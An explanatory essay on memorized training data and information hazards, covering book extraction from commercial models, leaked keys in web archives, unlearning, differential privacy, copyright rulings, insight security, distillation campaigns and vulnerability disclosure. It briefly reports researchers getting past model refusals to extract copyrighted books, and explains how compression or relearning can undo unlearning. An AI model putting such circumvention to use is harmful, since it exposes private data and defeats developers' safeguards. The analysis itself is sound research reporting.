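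By 2025 researchers could recover entire books from an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial models on 13 books between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model a book's opening words and, if it continued correctly, kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, and the researchers had to get around the refusals. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

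| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of requesting the text | Refused at first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and the longest was more than 9,000 words. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it. They used different settings for each model, so the table isn't a ranking.

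The choice of books makes memorization look more common than it is. Llama was already known to have memorized most of them, and even so, most of the experiments on the eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10% of the text. Famous novels are also quoted all over the web, whereas a medical letter may appear there once. The GPT-2 study is better evidence about private data, although that model was tiny by today's standards. Newer models have since replaced all four commercial models.

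### Keys can be replaced, medical histories can't

Many AI developers train on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The company Truffle Security searched the archive's December 2024 edition for passwords and keys. About 12,000 of those it found still worked, according to *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025). CPO Magazine's *Nearly 12,000 Live API Keys for AWS, MailChimp, and WalkScore Found* reports that the search covered 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages.

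Cybersecurity Help's *12,000 API keys and passwords found in DeepSeek's training data* reports secrets of 219 kinds, including nearly 1,500 keys for the email service Mailchimp. Website owners had written these into the code of public pages. About 63% of the exposed keys appeared on more than one page, which makes a model trained on the archive more likely to memorize them. But Truffle found the keys in training data, not in a model's answers, so the search doesn't show how many a model could reproduce.

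The remedy is to rotate the exposed keys and passwords. Truffle notified the companies involved and helped them fix the problem, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*.

People cannot replace a medical history that a model has memorized. They can change their home address, but moving is expensive, and someone hiding from a violent partner may already have moved once. People whose data has been memorized therefore depend on the developer to stop the model from producing it.

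### Filtering the answers

The quickest remedy is an output filter, which might block any answer that shares 50 consecutive words with a protected text. A developer can add a text to the protected list within hours, without changing the model's weights.

A filter that checks for matching runs of 50 words can miss a near-copy. If the model changes one word in every forty, no run of 50 words matches, but a reader still gets almost the whole text. A stricter filter will block more legitimate quotations. Facts are harder to filter than wording because a model can reveal a diagnosis in many different ways. The developer also has to keep a list of what to block, which creates another store of sensitive data unless the list contains only scrambled versions.

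Filters and refusals can still limit how much memorized text a model outputs. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of Harry Potter, but Ahmed and colleagues could often ask the other three models for more text hundreds of times without a refusal.

### Retraining the whole model or only part of it

A developer can remove the text from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This works if the developer finds every copy, because the new model is then never trained on the text. But RAND puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and nobody will spend that much on one deletion request.

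*Sharded training* reduces the retraining needed to delete data. The developer splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose training on all the data costs $1 million, and the developer uses 20 equal shards. Each shard's model then costs $50,000, so one deletion costs a twentieth of full retraining. If *k* deletions fall at random among *S* shards, the expected number of shards affected is

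*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With 20 shards, the costs are as follows if the developer collects the requests and handles them together:

| Documents to delete | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $50,000 |
| 10 | 8.0 | $401,000 |
| 50 | 18.5 | $923,000 |
| 100 | 19.9 | $994,000 |

With 50 documents, most of the saving is gone. Retraining after each request would be worse, because 50 retrainings would cost $2.5 million. European law normally gives companies a month to answer a deletion request, so they can batch some requests but not many.

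Repeated data is also harder to remove. If one person's address appears on 12 pages scattered at random, removing it affects about nine shards and costs $460,000. The developer could avoid this by putting related pages in the same shard, but would first have to work out which pages are related.

Saving the model at intervals helps a little. Suppose each shard's model learns from ten slices of data in order, and the developer saves a copy after each slice. If the unwanted document is in slice 7, the developer can go back to the copy saved after slice 6 and retrain on the last four slices for $20,000. If the document is equally likely to be in any of the ten slices, the average cost is $27,500.

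The main disadvantage is that each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data. This may be acceptable for a program that sorts photographs into categories, but language models benefit from large amounts of text, and combining twenty weak models doesn't produce a strong one. When Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues introduced the method in *Machine Unlearning*, it made deletion 4.63 times faster on a dataset of shopping records but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No leading developer appears to train its main language model this way.

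### Unlearning, and why the text comes back

*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been used. Most methods are approximate. They train the model a little more, making the unwanted text less likely while trying to preserve everything else. A simple version minimises

*L*<sub>keep</sub>(θ) − λ × *L*<sub>forget</sub>(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and each *L* measures how badly the model predicts a set of text. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the text to be forgotten, and λ sets how much weight this goal gets. The process takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for full retraining.

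A model can stop producing a text while its weights still contain most of the information. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test for this in 2024. They used unlearning on a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them. If unlearning had removed the other facts, this retraining shouldn't have brought them back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports recovery rates above 88% in their test. It also cites evidence that harmless training on an unrelated task can undo unlearning, so a company that adapts a model for customer service might restore the text by accident.

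Compression can also restore unlearned knowledge, without any training. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.47, and an engineer then compresses the model by rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.25. Both values become 0.5, so rounding erases the change. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) uses this to explain why compression can undo unlearning methods that make small changes across the whole model. In an earlier study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge in place, and that this rose to 83% after they compressed the weights to four bits each.

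A larger change would survive rounding but could damage the model's other abilities. Recent methods therefore try to make larger changes in fewer places. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) change only the layers that matter most for the unwanted text, and report that more of the forgetting survives compression (*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*). *TULIP* (2026) describes a method that withstands compression to eight bits but weakens at four.

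The results for a method called MASC are especially relevant because they cover memorized news and books. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) gives these scores, where lower means less remains:

| | Before compression | After compression to four bits |
|---|---|---|
| News, exact wording | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| News, facts | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Books, exact wording | 0.90 | 0.87 |
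| Books, facts | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The exact wording of the books stayed hidden and little of the news wording returned, but more of the facts in the news articles came back. A novelist may care mainly about the wording, while a patient cares about the facts. The lower score for facts in books doesn't necessarily mean the model forgot more of them, because compression can make a model worse at answering. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026), which compares 20 ways of scoring 150 unlearned models, found that some common scores fell after compression for many of the models.

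The strongest recent result comes from *RepSelect* (2026), where compression and further training on ordinary text raised the probability of the unwanted answers by at most 0.1 points. Retraining on closely related material recovered at least as much as either of these attacks with every method in the comparison. The test used knowledge of hazardous biology in a model with eight billion weights, so it isn't direct evidence about memorized letters or addresses.

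### Limiting what any one document can teach

A developer can instead limit memorization from the start with *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that the finished model would have been nearly the same without any one training example. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of training data that differ by one example, *M* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

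Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one example can multiply the chance of any result, and δ (delta) allows a small excess over that limit. Lower values give more privacy. The training program caps how far each example can move the weights, then adds random noise to hide the effect of any single example. The noise also makes it harder for the model to learn.

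In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion weights that it had trained this way from scratch. Its ε is 2, its δ is 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and each example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since *e*<sup>2</sup> is about 7.4, one sequence can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance. Suppose a model trained without one particular letter would produce the patient's ten-digit number once in 10 billion attempts. With the letter included, the chance would be at most one in about 1.2 billion, counting the allowance.

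Google ran the standard test on VaultGemma, with 50-token prompts and 50-token answers, and detected no memorization. But the training method made the model much less capable. Google compared its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, scored about 40%.

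The guarantee also weakens when information is repeated. If the same address appears in ten sequences, the multiplier can rise from *e*<sup>2</sup> to *e*<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million, which is too high to be a useful limit. Differential privacy therefore protects a letter that appears once much better than an address copied across forty web pages, so developers still need to remove duplicates.

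### What changes once the weights are public

People who have downloaded a model can avoid repairs and filters, just as a thief with stolen weights can. They can also try to extract memorized text as many times as they like, and they can see the exact probability of each token and use it to calculate how likely the model is to produce a passage.

| Remedy | Model kept on the developer's servers | Model with public weights |
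|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks known text for every user | Anyone can leave it out |
| Approximate unlearning | Makes the text harder to get, though later compression may restore it | Anyone can try to restore the text, and old copies are unchanged |
| Full retraining | Removes the text once the new model replaces the old one | Protects only people who switch to the new version |
| Sharded training | Does the same at lower cost | Same limit as full retraining |
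| Differential privacy | Limits memorization from the start | The same guarantee still applies |

Differential privacy limits how much a model's weights themselves can reveal about any one training example, so the guarantee holds whatever someone later does with the weights, including compressing them or training them further, unless they bring in the data from elsewhere.

Publishing an unlearned model after the original can draw attention to what was removed, because someone with both versions could look for passages that only the older one can complete. This risk is smaller if the developer also changes many other things between versions.

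### Does the law treat a model as a copy of its data?

If the weights contain personal data, European privacy law may give people rights over the model itself. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious in December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to decide case by case, and if the training was unlawful they can order the developer to delete data or even the model.

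Public weights make that standard harder to meet, because more people have more ways to extract data. It would be easier to argue that VaultGemma meets it than that most models do, at least for text that appears only once in its training data.

Copyright courts have disagreed about a similar question. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its answers were reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). EU law allows copying for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of large collections. The court accepted this defence for preparing the training data but not for the training itself. It found the lyrics "reproducibly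 fixed in the models" and said it didn't need to decide how memorization works in detail (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany, and lists an appeal as pending. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* says the court acknowledged that developers can't easily remove data from a trained model but still held them responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests filters, licences or retraining future versions. An output filter might stop the lyrics from appearing in answers, but it wouldn't remove the copy the court found in the weights.

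A week earlier, the English High Court had reached a different conclusion about Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The photo agency Getty Images argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the model's weights were not an infringing copy and did not contain one, because they held only patterns learned in training.

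The two cases involved different laws and different evidence. In Munich, simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics. The English judge had to decide what "infringing copy" means when someone imports a model. She gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and important, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026.

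If Getty wins, open-weight developers may have the most to lose. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the United Kingdom only when someone downloads the model. The web version runs on servers abroad, so Stability could probably keep offering it to British users.

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's top court. A Hungarian publisher brought it over news articles that Google's Gemini chatbot used in its answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his view that the text-and-data-mining exception generally covers training, contrary to the Munich ruling. But he considered the questions about training hypothetical and advised the court not to answer them. In the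 full text, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he says that some of his views on such matters are provisional.

Szpunar was stricter about chatbots' answers. He thinks a chatbot may infringe a publisher's rights if it retrieves an article and repeats its wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. The provider would be responsible if this copying was inherent in its business or if the provider hadn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it. That would give developers a legal reason to maintain good filters. The judges don't have to follow his advice and haven't ruled yet.

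American courts have mostly considered whether training is *fair use*, a defence that permits some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues describe two rulings that found it can be, with limits, and note that neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce much of their books. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they think this would be unsatisfactory policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.

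On that view, recovering most of a novel for $2.44 would be fairly strong evidence of a copy, and weaker evidence if it took thousands of attempts to get past a refusal. A developer could then improve its legal position by making extraction harder, even though the weights still contained the book.

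## What can be protected once a capability is known?

A court can order a developer to stop storing song lyrics, but nobody can order rival researchers to forget what they learned from a competitor's announcement. How much they learned depends on what the competitor disclosed:

| What becomes known | What other people still have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| That something is possible | Find a method, then carry it out | A demonstration of a new kind of AI model |
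| How it is done | Gather the money, equipment and skill | A published training method |
| A working tool | Find a target it works on | A leaked program for breaking into Windows computers |

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) named the risks from the first two in *Information Hazards*. An *information hazard* is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. It is an *idea hazard* when a general idea is enough to create the risk. Physicists with the right training and equipment could make a lot of progress towards a fission bomb from the bare idea, and seeing that somebody had built one would encourage them to try. A *data hazard* comes from specific information, such as the bomb's blueprint.

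Bostrom also describes an *attention hazard*, which can arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to work out which of the many ways to do harm are worth pursuing, and a public warning about the most dangerous one saves them that work.

### Why a demonstration speeds up the search

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that a problem can be solved. If it can, exactly one of ten equally likely methods will work. The first method the laboratory tries therefore has a 2% chance of success. After five failures, the laboratory has more reason to suspect that the problem is impossible, so the sixth method still has only a 2.2% chance.

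Now suppose a rival has shown that one of the ten methods works, without revealing which. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success. After five failures, the sixth has a 20% chance, nine times as high as it would be without the demonstration. If each attempt costs $1 million, the sixth is worth making for a prize of $5 million instead of $45 million. The demonstration therefore gives the laboratory a good reason to keep trying after several failures.

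### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. The training used *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said the model did better with more of this training and more time to reason. The company kept the details of the training secret and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

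The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement which general approach worked and that spending more on it would bring further gains. DeepSeek still tried some methods that failed. The R1 paper describes attempts to grade each step of the model's reasoning and to search through a tree of possible solutions, neither of which worked as well as rewarding correct final answers.

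Independent discovery probably explains some of the speed. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It also had its own preview ready within 69 days of OpenAI's, which suggests that it was already working on the problem. Moonshot announced a similar model in the same week as R1. Both companies may already have been close to the answer, or both may have taken the same hint from OpenAI, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

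The hint was useful only to companies with the resources to act on it. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, but that figure excluded earlier experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

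### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A case from October 2026 gives clearer evidence of independent discovery. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves three variables. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems were hard too.

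On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis was false, and Anthropic released its own proof later. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

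Two computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. They didn't try to match the best running time, which let them leave out some complications. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they had used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions.

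These authors could read a proof, and didn't just know that one existed. Their speed is therefore better evidence of how quickly people can improve on a published method than of how much a bare demonstration helps. Still, knowing the answer must have helped. Before October, anyone working on the hypothesis had to decide whether to look for a proof or a refutation, and most experts would have expected an attempt at refutation to fail.

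Anthropic's discovery was independent of OpenAI's announcement. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October, the same date Anthropic gives for its model's discovery of the main algorithm. OpenAI announced its proof ten days later. If OpenAI had kept its result secret, the hypothesis would still have been refuted.

A broader hint may have played some part. On 6 October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that they included a proof of the unique games conjecture, another famous problem in the same field. Anyone who saw the manuscripts had a reason to try a strong model on similar problems, though they contained no announcement that this particular hypothesis was false.

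Nobody has to worry about misuse in this case because, according to Voss, Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every combination only when a problem has more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables. But a dangerous discovery could spread just as fast if several companies had models capable of making it.

### How well can a company keep an insight secret?

An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or know-how that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's earlier work on securing model weights to cover algorithmic insights, drawing on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts.

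They describe four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect:

| Property | Easier to protect | Harder to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that someone can explain in a few sentences |
| Access | Only a small research team needs it | Engineers and support staff across the company need it |
| Medium | A few confidential documents | Code, slides, messages and people's memories |
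| Observability | A training trick that leaves no obvious sign in the model's answers | The idea of a model that reasons before answering |

Two more properties affect how much a thief would want the insight. *Transferability* is how easily it works with other models, tasks or hardware. Its *shelf life* depends on how soon someone replaces it with something better and how soon a competitor finds it independently.

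The most valuable insights can be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. The main idea of the transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, could have leaked in an overheard phone call. A slow connection can delay the theft of several terabytes of weights for years, but it does little to protect an idea that simple.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Most come from RAND's work on model weights, and six are new, including reading over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees and drawing information out of staff in conversation. The experts were most worried about attacks on people, such as bribery and planted job candidates. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords and careless former employees.

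The resulting *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and the corresponding protection for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private AI systems for internal testing; software that detects intrusions |
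| ISL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Most standard operations by leading states | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; soundproof rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
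| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings; no remote work; nobody working in two of the most secret compartments |

*Compartments* limit how much any one person can reveal. Suppose a researcher who prepares training data needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of text. At ISL3, a member of the recipe team writes a summary that leaves out the recipe itself, and the company logs the transfer. At ISL4, two members of that team have to approve the transfer, and the copy carries a hidden mark that identifies the recipient. At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe, and staff hand over the summary on a disk at a designated place.

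These rules would slow research down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover people's conversations and daily work. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that shielded rooms and similar measures were worth the money, while most of the experts from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

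Even ISL5 can't stop a rival from having the same idea independently. A company that expects competitors to find an insight within three months would have to pay for years of preparation to protect it for at most those three months. The highest levels make more sense for a company that expects to keep producing important secrets, as it might if its models did most of its research.

### Can an insight be worth more than a model?

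Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that some insights are more valuable than any single model because a thief can apply them to one model after another. Their example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before its publication could have used it to make every language model they trained afterward more useful.

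A stolen insight that halves the cost of training would save a thief $350 million on three models that would otherwise cost $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they lose much of their advantage once an equally capable open-weight model appears.

Whether a stolen model or a stolen training recipe is worth more depends on the thief. A criminal group with a few rented processors could run a stolen model but couldn't afford to train one, so a recipe would be worth only what a richer buyer would pay. A recipe also stops giving the thief an advantage if every competitor finds the same technique before the thief trains the second model, though it still saves the thief money on later models.

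Some techniques for improving a finished model are cheap enough for small groups to use. A better way to prompt a free model or connect it to other software can make it more capable without further training. Such techniques may therefore be worth stealing even for someone with little money.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without learning how the developer produced them. For example, a second model can learn how to approach programming problems by training on 100,000 of the first model's solutions, even though those solutions contain neither the first model's weights nor its training method.

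Developers use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Disputes arise when a competitor distills a developer's model against the developer's terms. The competitor can collect answers by using the service normally, so it doesn't have to break into anything. The developer can close the competitor's accounts, but the competitor keeps the answers it has already collected.

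In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had collected 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages 667 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer. Google described a separate attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberInsider reports that the agencies described millions of requests and billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The targets were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

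The advisory lists the models each company targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The companies spread the requests across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single provider would see all the activity. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the activity, MeriTalk reports.

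This is fairly specific evidence that the companies collected answers, but it is harder to tell how much they gained. The agencies, quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, but a count of requests can't establish that. Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions used to train a large model, although good answers to well-chosen questions can teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

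The White House had made a more limited claim in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). He also said the distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Both statements could be true if distilled models do well on popular tests but less well on unfamiliar work.

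The public replies are less detailed than the accusations. Before the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier claims and said Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. That reply came from the government, not the companies. DeepSeek had made a narrower denial in 2025, when it published the R1 paper in *Nature*. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train its base model would have included some AI-written text. That denial is more believable because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, but it doesn't cover the later activity described in the advisory.

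Developers can hide a model's reasoning, check who is behind an account and look for groups of accounts asking similar questions. These steps make distillation slower and more expensive but can't prevent it entirely, because a detailed answer that helps a paying customer is also good training material.

### Software exploits and patches

An *exploit* is a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw. Like a stolen insight, a published exploit can't be recalled. But the software's maker can release a *patch*, an update that removes the flaw, and the exploit stops working on every computer that installs the patch.

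EternalBlue exploited a flaw in how Windows shared files over a network. The NSA developed it and kept it secret until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in 2017. Microsoft had already released a patch, reportedly after a warning from the NSA.

| Date in 2017 | What happened | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft released the patch for supported versions of Windows | 0 |
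| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | The WannaCry attack began | 59 |
| 27 June | The NotPetya attack began | 105 |

WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The patch for supported versions of Windows had been available for almost two months, but Microsoft made one freely available for the older Windows XP only after the attack had begun.

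NotPetya also spread using passwords it collected from infected computers, so it could reach patched machines on the same network. The patch protected those machines from one exploit, but not from the attackers' other methods.

An exploit stops working one computer at a time, as owners install the patch. If a flaw affects a million computers and owners patch half of the vulnerable ones each month, 250,000 are still vulnerable after two months. A patch can also help attackers find the flaw, since they can compare the old and new versions of the program. GLM-5.3, for example, built its Firefox attacks from published fixes.

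The PHP flaws of October 2026 put defenders under more pressure. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. On 21 October, its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of serious flaws in PHP leaked early. This was an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because attackers could learn where to look from the rumour even if it didn't explain the flaws. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would act faster than website owners could. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

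Within five days of the patches' release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks on real websites, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Working exploits therefore existed within days, but the patches and temporary restrictions may have limited the damage. Five days is too short to be sure, especially since attackers often keep quiet after breaking in.

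### Restricted release and Project Glasswing

If a new AI model can find many such flaws, its developer can give defenders access first. Anthropic did this in April 2026 by giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had Mythos for at least seven weeks before the public could use a comparable Anthropic model, and for longer before anyone could use one without safeguards. Their access was never quite exclusive, because a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

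Competition may have shortened the lead further, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large jump in hacking ability that month. A company that restricts its model can't hold everyone else back for long when a competitor reaches a similar level at almost the same time.

The defenders' gain from early access also depends on what Mythos could do that older models couldn't. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Defenders need a model mainly to find flaws so they can fix them, while attackers also need to exploit them, so the measured jump may have helped attackers more. That supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, but it makes the benefit to Glasswing's members harder to estimate.

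Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the total.

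The true share of flaws fixed may be higher. Mozilla's 271 Firefox repairs alone outnumber all the fixes in the ledger, so the ledger probably leaves out some repairs or counts them differently. Even if ten times as many flaws had been fixed as it shows, more than half would remain unfixed.

Flaws have become easy to find, but someone still has to confirm each report, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Volunteers maintain many widely used programs in their spare time. If a model sends 50 reports a week to a project whose volunteers can handle ten, 280 reports will be waiting after seven weeks. More time or volunteers would help that project more than a better model.

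A private list of unfixed flaws is also a valuable secret, because someone who stole it could exploit the flaws without Mythos. Each report loses most of its value when the patch reaches users, so faster repairs also reduce the damage from a leak.

### When does secrecy help?

Suppose attackers who know about a flaw do $100,000 of damage a day, and a patch takes 30 days to write and install. If the person who finds the flaw publishes it at once, attackers can use it for 30 days and do $3 million of damage. If the finder tells nobody and attackers discover the flaw on day 90, they do the same damage three months later, because nobody has started on a patch. If the finder tells only the software's maker, the patch is in place by day 30, before attackers discover the flaw, and they do no damage. If they discover it on day 10 instead, they can use it for 20 days and do $2 million of damage.

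In this example, secrecy prevents damage only if somebody uses the time to repair the flaw. Security researchers therefore usually tell the maker first and publish later, often with a deadline so that the maker can't postpone the repair indefinitely.

Many dangerous capabilities can't be patched the way software can be. If an insight made it much easier to design a biological weapon, nobody could update the human body to make that insight useless. Secrecy would delay the danger until somebody else had the same insight, and governments and hospitals could use that time to prepare. The argument for secrecy is strongest when the information is detailed, few people are close to finding it, and its use could cause great harm.

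The first argument for openness is that those conditions often fail. Rivals may already be near the same discovery, as they were with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and customers can learn some insights by using the product. In such cases, secrecy delays honest researchers as well as dangerous ones. Publication also lets outsiders check and improve a result. OpenAI arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, to study its proof with the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, and other researchers simplified the proof within days.

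Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who notices an effort to conceal a line of research may conclude that the research is worth pursuing.

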